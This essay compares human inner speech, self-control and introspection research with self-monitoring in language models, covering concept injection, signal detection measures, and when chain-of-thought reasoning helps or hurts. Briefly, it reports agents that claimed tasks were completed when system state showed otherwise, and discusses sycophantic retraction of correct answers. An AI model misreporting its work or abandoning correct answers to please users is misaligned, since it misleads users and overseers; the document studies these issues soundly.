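# What the psychology of inner speech and self-regulation predicts about self-monitoring in language models

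## What is being compared, and what would count as a successful prediction?

Self-monitoring is the detection of errors, changes or unusual states in one's own output or processing. People do it constantly, as when a speaker stops to correct a wrong name or a driver notices growing drowsiness. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text that resembles self-monitoring when they write that an earlier step was wrong, state their confidence as a number or give reasons for their answers. A system's statement about its own knowledge, reasons, state or likely behaviour is a self-assessment. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, would like to rely on self-assessments. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) lists three oversight practices that already do: reading a model's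 written reasoning, asking a model to criticise its own work, and asking it how sure it is.

Psychologists have studied the human versions of these abilities for much longer. They have found that people talk themselves through tasks, hold back wrong responses with uneven success, and often misreport why they acted. They have also proposed mechanisms for these behaviors, which can yield predictions about language models if models work in similar ways. Whether models do is an empirical question. It is hard to answer because models learn from human writing, so they will resemble people in many ways that have nothing to do with a shared mechanism.

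### The research on people

Inner speech is silent talk to oneself in words. Private speech is talk aloud addressed to oneself, common in young children. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky connected the two in the 1930s. On his account, as Alderson-Day and Fernyhough recount in *Inner Speech* (2015), a child first solves problems in conversation with an adult, then takes over more of the work while talking aloud, and finally carries on the conversation silently, in an abbreviated form. Vygotsky thought the main purpose of this talk was verbal self-regulation, which means using words to guide one's own behaviour. Experimenters test the idea by articulatory suppression, in which participants repeat a word aloud to block inner speech while they do another task. Any second task takes attention and could lower performance, so a careful experiment adds a condition in which participants tap out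 a spatial pattern instead. The results support a role for inner speech only if repeating the word lowers performance more than tapping does. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Inner Speech* (2023), the evidence suggests that inner speech helps with planning, switching between tasks and checking impulses, but is not essential to them.

Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back a strong but wrong response or ignore a distracting one. Diamond (2020), in *Executive functions*, divides it into response inhibition and interference control. In one task that Diamond describes, a child must point to the smaller amount of candy to get the larger. Young children tend to point at the amount they want. More children succeed at a younger age when numerals stand in for the candy, which suggests that many of the errors come from seeing the candy rather than from misunderstanding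 the rule. Inhibitory control is also hard to measure. Diamond warns that almost no task draws on a single ability, so a child may fail a test of inhibition because of poor memory. *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control* adds that familiar tests often have low validity and poor reliability, including the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Predictions about models that rest on these human measures can be no more reliable than the measures themselves.

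Research on introspective report examines what people can truthfully say about their own minds. According to Von Eckhardt's *Introspection, psychology of* (2017), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people usually explain their own responses by consulting an implicit common-sense theory of what causes such responses. When that theory is wrong, people confabulate, meaning that they give a false account of their own action or state without intending to deceive. In a related finding, called choice blindness, people fail to report that an experimenter has secretly replaced their choice with the option they rejected. But some introspective reports are reliable, and Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon used a model of how people generate these reports to specify the conditions under which they are. The prediction that "models will confabulate, as people do" is therefore too vague,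 because people confabulate only under some conditions.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which an illustrative model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program draws one token from this distribution, say "all", and appends it to the text. The model then takes in the longer text and assigns 0.77 to "the". This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the response. A token's surprisal measures how unexpected it was, and equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In base 2, "all" has a surprisal of about 1.2 bits and "that" about 3.6.

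A language model processes text using weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay fixed while the model runs. It also computes activations, internal numbers that change with the text. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, the computation for a new token can also draw on the activations at earlier tokens. This matters for self-monitoring in two ways. The model's earlier output returns as more text in its context, with no separate record of which words the model chose. And unless someone interferes with the network, the activations follow from the text, so a second copy of the model given the same text would compute essentially the same numbers.

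A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The model conditions on everything in its context, so an intermediate result in the chain is available to all later steps. Faithfulness is a separate property, which is how far a stated reason or chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer.

Jurafsky and Martin divide training into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, it does the same with example replies to instructions. Both stages train by imitation, adjusting the weights to make the words of an existing text more probable. The last two stages use reinforcement. Preference alignment pushes the model towards whichever of two replies a human or another model ranked higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then rewards correct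 responses to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Rewarding the right answer does not in itself favour a faithful chain of thought over an unfaithful one that reaches the same answer.

### Three kinds of self-monitoring

"Metacognition" usually means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, but Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on its meaning in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Its uses range from simply revising a draft to judging competence from internal representations. At least three of the abilities it covers need separate evidence.

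One kind of self-monitoring is checking one's output, a text or an action that already exists, against evidence that anyone can inspect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents (models that act through other software) that reported tasks as completed when the state of the system showed otherwise. Inspecting the system is enough to catch such an error, without access to the model's internals, and developers can make this a routine step after each action.

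Reporting one's internal state is different because the report is about the activations themselves. The main experimental tool is concept injection, which adds the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations while it runs. The model is then asked whether anything is unusual. Because the injected pattern doesn't come from the text, the right answer depends on something that a reader of the prompt cannot see. A model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outsider with the same observable evidence lacks. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule could detect interventions reliably, yet it would contain no representation of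 its own state as a state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a similar standard, following criteria from the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey. The report must be accurate, and it must arise from a representation of the internal state, not from a direct translation of that state into language. This seems the right standard for a claim about introspection, though the threshold rule would be good enough for an engineer who only wants a warning that the activations were altered.

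Another kind of self-monitoring is forecasting one's own behaviour. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) compares models' predictions about whether they will refuse a request with how often they refuse variants of it. A good forecast could come from something internal to the model or from general knowledge of how chat assistants behave. In the second case, an outsider with the same knowledge would forecast just as well.

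A model with these abilities may still not act on what it detects. Psychologists distinguish monitoring from control, and *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that language models often do not use monitoring signals to regulate their behaviour.

### The test for a prediction

A human finding yields a successful prediction about models only if the prediction meets three conditions. It must follow from the human mechanism, not just from the observation that people behave in a certain way. It must specify what result would refute it. It must also differ from the predictions of rival explanations, which account for the model's behaviour without a human-like mechanism.

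Much of the published resemblance between people and models does not meet the last requirement. For instance, people more readily judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models show the same bias. Belief may interfere with logic in models as it does in people, or the models may have learned the pattern from text written by people who have the bias.

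That second possibility competes with imitation as an explanation. Liu and colleagues report the view that apparent metacognition in models is a by-product of replicating patterns in the training data. Apologies, for example, often follow complaints, whether or not there was a mistake. Researchers can distinguish imitation from a human-like mechanism where people's descriptions of themselves differ from their behaviour in the laboratory, because a model that copied the descriptions would get the laboratory result wrong. But the training data also contain psychology papers, so there is reason to distrust the result when a researcher runs a famous experiment on a model unchanged.

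A model's architecture can also explain why a prediction succeeds. If inner speech helps people with hard problems, one might predict that models will do better when they write out their reasoning, and they often do. But each written token also adds another pass through the network and a place to store intermediate results, so the architecture alone is reason to expect a gain. The result therefore doesn't count for or against the human account. The experiment lacks a control like the tapping condition in studies of articulatory suppression.

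The remaining rival explanation is training incentives. If raters tended to prefer agreeable replies, a model may retract a correct answer after an objection without having detected anything. This is sycophancy, which means abandoning or altering an answer to agree with the user. Incentives can also discourage admissions of ignorance. In one sample of preference data in Jurafsky and Martin, the rejected reply to "What is malaria?" is "I don't know what malaria is." Rejecting that reply is sensible, but many such pairs could make a model less ready to admit ignorance in general, whatever information it has.

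The rival explanations have to meet the same standard, because "it is only imitation" can explain any result unless someone has to say in advance what imitation implies. Ku and colleagues describe a definite prediction by Thomas McCoy and co-workers, who reasoned from the training objective alone that models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency ought not to matter. As predicted, GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The figures are no guide to current models, but the gap is evidence for the imitation explanation because no theory of human counting would have predicted it.

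Singh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to concept injection. In an experiment with only normal and injected trials, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so even a perfect score cannot show which one the model's reports track. They therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards the concept. The model should flag those trials too if it detects anything unusual, but not if it detects only interventions.

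### Sensitivity and criterion

Many experiments on self-monitoring use a yes-or-no question, such as whether something changed, whether an answer was wrong, or whether the model will refuse. The share of real changes that the model reports is a poor score because it mixes the ability to detect a change with the readiness to report one. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of hypnosis, which sometimes improves recall but also increases the number of false memories. Hypnotised people may remember more, or they may only be more willing to report memories they are unsure of.

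Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each trial produces some amount of evidence for a change, varying from trial to trial but larger on average when there was one, and that the observer says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold, the criterion. The hit rate H is the proportion of "yes" answers on trials with a change, and the false-alarm rate F is the proportion on trials without one. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two distributions of evidence, in standard deviations:

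d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.77) is about 0.75 and z(0.23) is about −0.75. A d' of 0 means the observer cannot tell change from no change. The position of the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls a positive value conservative for models that must decide when to act.

The following numbers are invented. Three observers each face a long series of trials, half of which contain a change.

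| Invented observer | Changes reported (H) | False alarms (F) | d' | c | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 | 77% |
| Very cautious | 13% | 0.4% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 56% |
| Insensitive | 13% | 13% | 0 | 1.1 | 50% |

For the neutral observer, d' is 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5. For the very cautious one, it is −1.13 − (−2.63), also 1.5. The two have the same evidence and differ only in how much of it they require before reporting a change. The cautious and the insensitive observer report the same share of changes, although the cautious one detects them fairly well and the insensitive one not at all. A low report rate is therefore compatible with covert detection, which is registering a change without reporting it. Distinguishing covert detection from no detection requires the false alarms or some measure other than the report.

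A model that always answers "yes" reports every change, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%, so Ferrara scores it at d' = 0. To measure false alarms, Ferrara pairs every intervention with a sham run in which nothing changes. Ferrara also adds an observer that sees only the visible text, to establish how much an outsider could have inferred.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d' is independent of response bias only if both distributions of evidence are normal and have the same spread, which can be tested with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. Small samples also make d' hard to estimate. The very cautious observer would most likely produce no false alarms in a hundred unchanged trials, and because z(0) is minus infinity, an experiment of ordinary size could not determine its sensitivity. Judgements about one's own correctness need an additional correction, since the evidence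 that makes a task easy also makes errors easy to spot. Liu and colleagues describe the usual correction, which is to compute a sensitivity for confidence ratings, called meta-d', and divide it by the d' of the task. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information available from the evidence behind the answer, and a lower ratio means that some of it is lost.

A theory of human perception may not describe language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the theory's central assumption on models' judgements of whether a text came from an AI. If the assumption holds, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should move the criterion but not sensitivity (d'). In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers were not already nearly uniform, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d' in three, which is reasonable support. The result also means that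 the criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model, so report rates from experiments with different wording are not comparable. In 24 of the study's 72 comparisons, the criterion did not move at all because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text, whatever share the prompt stated. Such uniform answers provide almost no evidence about sensitivity in either direction.

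## Does talking to oneself help people control what they do?

Vygotsky's theory of verbal self-regulation began as a disagreement with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget about why young children talk aloud when nobody is listening. Piaget described the habit in 1923 and called it egocentric speech. He saw it as poor conversation by children who could not yet take a listener's point of view, and he expected better conversation to replace it. Vygotsky, as Winsler recounts in *Still Talking to Ourselves after All These Years*, thought instead that children's talk to themselves develops out of their conversations with adults.

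Vygotsky also held that speech changes as it becomes internal, whereas the behaviourist John Watson thought it just grew quieter until it was silent. According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, Vygotsky expected the grammar of inner speech to shrink to something like notes, because the speaker already knows the topic. He also expected its words to take on personal associations. The word "interview", said silently, might bring with it the worry about an appointment and the need to prepare for it. Fernyhough later proposed that inner speech is condensed by default and expands into something closer to full dialogue under stress or difficulty.

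Alexander Luria, Vygotsky's student and colleague, developed the theory's claim that speech gradually comes to govern a child's actions. The claim has held up in part. Winsler reports that three-year-olds generally do better on tests of executive function when an experimenter asks them to name the relevant feature of the task aloud. But Vygotsky wrote about spontaneous private speech, not speech that an experimenter requests, and Winsler notes that Western readers were quick to confuse the two. Children also often use a verbal strategy that doesn't improve their performance, and some keep using it for a long time. They also talk to themselves in pretend play and to practise language, which has nothing to do with control. So words can guide action, but a child who recites a rule isn't necessarily being guided by it.

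### Blocking inner speech

People tend to talk to themselves more when a task is hard, which is also when they make more mistakes, so observation alone cannot show what the talk contributes. Experimenters have to intervene. In articulatory suppression, they have people repeat a word such as "the", which occupies the system that plans speech. In the standard model of working memory (the short-term holding of information during a task), people keep words available by silently rehearsing them, and the memory of their sound fades within a second or two if they stop. Someone who is repeating "the" cannot easily rehearse anything else. People who read a list of words normally confuse the ones that sound alike, but under articulatory suppression this confusion typically disappears, which suggests that the method stops them from storing the words as sounds. Because repeating a word is also a distraction,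 the experiments below compare it with a non-verbal task such as tapping a foot.

The best-known experiments use simple arithmetic. Participants work through a list of numbers, adding throughout, subtracting throughout, or alternating between the two. Alternating takes longer, and *The role of inner speech in task switching* (Emerson and Miyake, 2003) found that articulatory suppression sharply increased the extra time. Emerson and Miyake then varied the difficulty of the tasks, the number of tasks and the type of cue for the next task. Only the type of cue changed the effect of suppression. They concluded that people use inner speech to remind themselves which task comes next, and that they need this reminder less when a plus or minus sign is printed beside the problem. The effect of the cue is stronger evidence than the slowing itself, because we would expect a mere distraction to slow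 people more when the tasks were harder.

In *Working memory and the control of action*, Baddeley, Chincotta and Adlam found a compatible result in seven experiments with addition and subtraction. Articulatory suppression mainly slowed people on lists that alternated between the two operations, whereas more demanding second tasks slowed them on both alternating and non-alternating lists. Inner speech therefore seems to have a narrower role than supplying general attention.

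It is less clear what that narrower job is. When tasks alternate strictly (ABAB), the extra time combines two costs. The mixing cost is the time added by keeping two tasks ready instead of one, and the switching cost is the further time added by changing task on a particular trial. Researchers can separate them with an AABB order, in which half the trials repeat the previous task. *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations* (Kray, Gaspard and colleagues, 2013) reports that in most studies suppression increased mixing costs but not switching costs, and that tapping did not have this effect. One possible reason is that suppression reduces the advantage of repeating a task, an idea supported by the first experiment in *The phonological loop in task alternation and task repetition*. If people can no longer keep the current task active, they must retrieve it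 again even when it has not changed, which slows every trial in a mixed list.

Laurent, Millot and colleagues (2016), in *Inner Speech sustains Predictable Task Switching*, tried to measure inner speech directly, from the electrical activity of the throat muscles. In their AABB experiment, 23 students took on average 2,167 milliseconds per problem when doing a single task, 2,498 when repeating a task in a mixed list and 2,662 when switching. The muscle signal rose by 1.64 units from single-task to repeat trials (the mixing cost) but by only 0.30 from repeat to switch trials (the switching cost), consistent with the suppression studies. But the signal was a total over the whole response time, and both the total and the response time rose by about 15% from single-task to repeat trials. The students may therefore have taken longer without talking to themselves any more intensively.

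Researchers also disagree about whether inner speech helps people remember the rule or their place in the sequence. Kray and colleagues describe evidence that articulatory suppression does more harm when people must remember which task comes next than when the position of the stimulus indicates it. In *Maintaining task set against distraction*, participants had to remember the rules of one task while they completed another, and suppression had no effect on their performance. The arithmetic experiments can't settle this, because someone who loses their place in the sequence also loses track of which operation to apply.

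### Holding back a response

Besides switching between tasks, people sometimes need to hold back a response. In a go/no-go task, they press a key for one signal and do nothing for another. Tullett and Inzlicht (2010), in *The voice of self-control*, gave participants an ordinary version of this task and a version that also required switching. During the task, participants either repeated the word "computer" or drew circles with their non-dominant hand. They made more "go" responses while speaking than while drawing, and the difference was larger in the switching version.

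A greater tendency to respond looks more like a shift of criterion than a loss of sensitivity. The participants may have distinguished the signals just as well but needed less evidence before pressing. It is also unclear how speech helps, because the effect was larger in the switching version. Speech may directly help people stop themselves from pressing, or it may help them remember which signal to ignore. If it helps them remember, the finding belongs with those on task switching.

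Gaillard, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2012), in *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge*, tested people's ability to produce a habitual response separately from their ability to avoid one. Fifty-seven students pressed keys to follow a dot around four locations for 1,440 trials, without being told that the locations followed a repeating sequence. They then had to generate the sequence, and afterwards one as different from it as possible. One group said "ba" in time with a metronome (articulatory suppression), another tapped a foot to it, and a control group did neither. Articulatory suppression specifically impaired the attempt to avoid the learned sequence. The students in that group could still recognise fragments of the sequence, so they had not forgotten it. Gaillard and colleagues also describe a card-sorting experiment by Kevin Dunbar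 and Deborah Sussman, in which suppression, but not listening for tones, made people more likely to persist with an old rule after it had changed.

The evidence from people's everyday habits is much weaker. Gade and Paelecke (2019), in *Talking matters*, gave 163 people four tests of resisting a distracting response and two of task switching, along with questionnaires about inner speech. People who scored one standard deviation higher on silently evaluating and motivating themselves were about 10 milliseconds less affected by distracting arrows, where the average effect was 98 milliseconds. They were also 6 milliseconds less affected by the irrelevant position of a shape. Switching tasks did not slow them any less. The two main questionnaires yielded 48 coefficients relating a type of inner speech to the size of a distraction or switching effect. Four were statistically significant in the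 predicted direction and three in the opposite one, so the study gives little support to the idea that people who habitually talk to themselves have better control.

### People who report little inner speech

People may do badly under articulatory suppression because control requires inner speech, or because they are used to having it and have had no time to find a substitute. Studying people who have managed with little inner speech for years is one way to tell which explanation is right.

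Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot, all recruited from a pool of 1,037 people who had completed a questionnaire about how they think. In a memory task, participants read five words and typed them in order. In a rhyme task, they judged whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. In a switching task, they had to alternate between adding and subtracting 3, with a cue in some blocks and no cue in one.

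| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar words recalled in the right position, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar-sounding words recalled in the right position, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes with similar spelling judged correctly | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes with different spelling judged correctly | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct answers when switching without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |

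People with less inner speech did reliably worse on the memory and rhyme tasks. In task switching, the amount of inner speech predicted neither speed nor accuracy, even without a cue, the condition in which suppression does the most harm. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that people with little inner speech have other strategies that work equally well. Talking aloud does not seem to be the substitute, since only 13 of the 46 people with less inner speech said they did so during the switching task, compared with 20 of the 47 with more. Talking aloud may have helped in the memory and rhyme tasks, where the difference between the groups disappeared among participants who reported doing it. But participants chose whether to talk, and some of these subgroups were very small.

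The switching result is easy to overstate. Both groups got more than 93% of the answers right, which left little room for a difference, and the sample was too small to detect small effects reliably. Many of the 46 also reported some inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and analyses in advance. A more direct test would apply articulatory suppression to both groups. If people with little inner speech switch tasks by other means, suppression should impair their switching less.

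Forming the groups by self-report raises a harder problem, because people are often wrong about their own minds. Some of the 46 may use inner speech without noticing it, and if so, their normal task switching would not be evidence about whether switching requires inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that their measures cannot distinguish a lack of inner speech from a lack of awareness of it. Still, the poorer recall and rhyming suggest that the reports reflect a real difference, since failing to notice inner speech should not make rhyming harder. A difference in conscientiousness could affect both the questionnaire and the tests, but it would probably affect task switching too.

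The suppression experiments have measurement problems of their own. De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, reviewed 147 studies from the past decade and found no validated standard for the method. Participants repeat anything from "la" to "December" or "753", aloud, in a whisper or silently, at a fixed pace or their own. If they repeat it silently, the experimenter cannot verify that they are doing it. These choices affect how much memory the repetition task uses, and the control task has to use the same amount. Reciting the months, as some of Baddeley and colleagues' participants did, requires keeping one's place in a list, which foot tapping does not. That extra demand on memory could cause part of the harm that researchers attribute to lost inner speech. The arithmetic findings are fairly safe from this objection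 because the effect depends so much on cues, but it applies more strongly to a single comparison between speaking and drawing circles.

### What the evidence predicts

The best-supported prediction is that talking to oneself should help most when a person has to remember a rule, or their place in a sequence, and nothing in view reminds them of it. Providing a cue should remove much of the benefit, while making each step harder should matter less. If self-talk helped equally with and without the cue, the theory that it works as a reminder would be wrong. This prediction is useful to test on a language model's chain of thought because, if writing helps simply by providing more computation, the benefit should grow with difficulty.

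Self-talk should also help little on practised tasks. Suppression does comparatively little harm when people repeat one familiar operation, and it did not specifically impair the students who were reproducing a learned sequence. But the prediction depends on how much practice people have had. Kray and colleagues asked 89 children aged 8 to 13 to name each task aloud before doing it, and naming reduced the mixing cost only for those who had first practised switching in silence. For the others, remembering to speak was probably one more instruction to follow. Self-talk may therefore help most at an intermediate stage, when people know the task well enough to talk about it but still have to keep the rule in mind. The prediction of little benefit applies only once they can do the task without attending to the rule.

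Finally, words should not be necessary for control. People who report little inner speech switch tasks about as well as others, and suppressing inner speech usually makes people slower or less accurate, but they can still do the task. Neither finding rules out that highly condensed inner speech helps, since it may involve too little articulation for suppression to block. Still, a system that produces no words to itself could control what it does well. A system could also state the right rule and fail to follow it, since children often recite strategies that do not help them.

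## Does written reasoning do for a model what inner speech does for a person?

People and language models both do better on some problems when encouraged to think step by step. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) found that misleading similarities of meaning also lowered the performance of both on a word-analogy task, but they consider it unclear whether thinking in steps helps the two for similar reasons. Psychologists have to infer the reason in people from experiments such as articulatory suppression, whereas much of the reason in a model follows from its architecture.

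### What writing adds to the computation

A transformer computes in a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the one below, so it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces a token. Suppose it has to work through a long list of additions and subtractions, in which each total depends on the one before. To answer at once, it must fit the whole calculation into its layers. If it writes down each total instead, that total becomes input to the next pass through the network, which then has only one operation to perform. Gaskin's *Egocentric Speech in Children and Machines* cites a proof that the network's depth limits how many serial steps a model can take when it answers directly, but that a model can take more steps the more it writes before answering.

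Written tokens store intermediate results and also change which parts of the earlier text most influence the next token. Gaskin compares the storage to a spider building a web. The spider does not have to remember the distance it measured for an earlier thread, because the threads already in place guide the next one.

The content of the tokens matters. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots. The dots gave the model extra computation but no intermediate results, and its accuracy did not improve. For that model, at least, extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of writing. However, Gaskin reports that models kept about 90% of their performance when the worked examples in the prompt contained invalid reasoning, as long as the examples were relevant to the question and in a coherent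 order. The examples seem to supply a format for reasoning that the model has already learned from its training text.

### Memory aid, cue and plan

In 2023, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions such as looking something up. They compared this reasoning to inner speech, citing Vygotsky and Luria on verbal self-regulation. How well the comparison holds depends on which function of inner speech is meant.

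As a memory aid, a chain of thought is more like notes on paper than inner speech. People must keep rehearsing words to remember them, whereas a written token stays unchanged in the model's context. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares the chain of thought to a notebook. METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, calls it a scratchpad for memory and planning, and warns against reading it as a narrative of the model's reasoning. Human findings that depend on forgetting, such as the confusion of words that sound alike, therefore give no reason to expect the same in a model.

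Written reasoning should be less useful as a reminder to a model than self-talk is to a person. Self-talk helps people mainly when nothing in view reminds them of the next task, but a model's instructions usually remain in its context. If writing worked mainly as a reminder, it would add little for a model, even on harder problems. But Lanham and colleagues found that models relied more on their written reasoning in harder versions of an addition task, which fits the idea that writing helps by adding serial steps. They did not vary cues and difficulty together, as Emerson and Miyake did with people. Reminders may still play a part, especially in long tasks where the instruction is far back in the text.

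Researchers have tested planning in both people and GPT-4 with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, describes a system called Tree of Thoughts, in which GPT-4 wrote out several possible next steps, evaluated them and dropped the hopeless ones. It solved 74% of problems, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 alone. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked 640 people to think aloud as they played and had another 60 play without that instruction. On the same problems, the people thinking aloud found the solution 49% of the time and the others 53%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those thinking aloud also took longer, averaging 125 seconds compared with 118, and the same problems were hard for both groups. So people do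 not need to voice a plan to make one, though those not asked to think aloud could still use inner speech. GPT-4 planned far better when it wrote its plans down, but part of the gain came from the search program that organised the writing.

Buckner proposes that a language model is better compared to inner speech itself, as one component of a larger mind, than to a thinker whose chain of thought is its inner speech. A language model on its own, he argues, lacks memories that carry over between conversations, lasting goals and a stable point of view, and only mimics their effects on what people write. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but if the user then deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of the anger remains. The model is good at describing problems in words that other components can use. Buckner's example is a Google robot called Inner Monologue. One component describes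 the scene and another reports whether an action succeeded. Both add their sentences to a shared prompt, which the language model uses to write the next step. When a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

The proposal suits robots and other agents better than a model solving a mathematics problem by itself. Buckner restricts his criticism to "pure" language models such as GPT-3, and developers have since added memory and tools to many systems. But the proposal does show that written reasoning must affect a system's behavior if the other components receive only the sentences, as they do in the robot. In a single model, the internal computation may determine the answer before the model writes anything.

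### Tasks on which words do harm

Psychology isn't needed to explain why writing helps models with arithmetic, so a stricter test of the comparison is whether writing makes models worse at tasks where putting things into words makes people worse. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a face in words were afterwards worse at recognising it. This effect, called verbal overshadowing, also occurs with other things that are hard to describe, but not with spoken statements or logical problem solving. A common explanation is that people recognise a face by the arrangement of its parts, while a description lists the parts one by one.

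Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six tasks on which verbal thinking makes people perform worse. They predicted that a chain of thought would harm models only on tasks where models should share the limitation behind the human failure. In one task, artificial grammar learning, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them. People often learn such patterns without being able to state them, and some studies, though not all, find that people do worse when they look for explicit rules. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without a chain of thought, then with one.

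| Task | Harm predicted? | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, accuracy | Yes | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
| Recognising a face among five, accuracy | Yes | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
| Learning labels with exceptions, passes needed | Yes | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency, accuracy | No | 53.2% → 93.9% | 62.7% → 58.8% |
| Judging the water level in tilted cups, accuracy | No | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% |
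| Choosing the best flat (easiest version), accuracy | No | 80% → 87% | 72% → 84% |

The predictions of harm were mostly correct. In the grammar task, written reasoning lowered accuracy in seven of the eight models tested with and without it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the exception, barely changed. All six models did worse at recognising faces, five of them reliably. The most quoted result is a gap of 36.3 points between GPT-4o answering directly and o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers). On a subset of the grammar problems, GPT-4o scored 94% and o1-preview scored 57.7%. We cannot attribute that whole gap to reasoning because the models differ, so GPT-4o's own fall of 23 points when it reasoned in writing is better evidence.

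The task with exceptions gives the best evidence about the cause. Each model had to learn labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it every time. When GPT-4o answered directly, it labelled all ten correctly by the second or third pass. With a chain of thought, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. People who explain the labels to themselves are also drawn to broad rules.

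The face task is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism. Liu, Geng and colleagues gave all the faces in a problem the same age group, hair colour and other easily described features, so relying on a description would give poor results. In the human experiment, the description also competes with the memory of a face that is no longer visible, whereas the models had the original picture throughout and failed because they made less use of it.

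The results on the other three tasks only partly matched the predictions. On the logic task, most models were near chance when they answered directly, which left them little room to get worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of them at 73.2%, fell to 68.2% with a chain of thought, as the human finding would suggest. The 2024 version of *Mind Your Step* reported no negative effects on these tasks, whereas the 2025 version describes the effects as mixed. More generally, if writing doesn't harm a model, one can always say that the human limitation didn't apply to it, so the prediction is only as good as the reasons given in advance for thinking the limitation would apply.

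Psychology was still a useful guide to where models fail. On a conference poster, Liu, Geng and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chains of thought, and found that their own tasks produced more and larger failures. Models probably did not simply copy people's descriptions of themselves here, since people generally recommend thinking a problem through.

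Later work on reasoning models confirms that more writing can hurt performance, but it does not repeat the grammar or face tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what other people believe or intend. Long reasoning was associated with failure, and limiting the number of reasoning tokens helped. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking improved answers about social intent but worsened answers to some trick questions about wording and physics. Both results could occur without anything like verbal overshadowing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a rival explanation by Wu and colleagues, in which each written step carries some risk of error, so accuracy first rises with length and then falls. That explanation covers overlong reasoning in general, but not why GPT-4o should get stuck at eight vehicles out of ten.

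### Does the text affect the answer?

The comparison with verbal self-regulation assumes that the words guide what the model does. But a model could also settle on an answer first and then write a justification that doesn't affect it. Lanham and colleagues tested this by interfering with the reasoning of a 2023 Anthropic model. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

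How much the written reasoning influenced the model's answers had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On questions from a Chinese civil service examination, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the reasoning influenced the answers more than on any other task except algebra.

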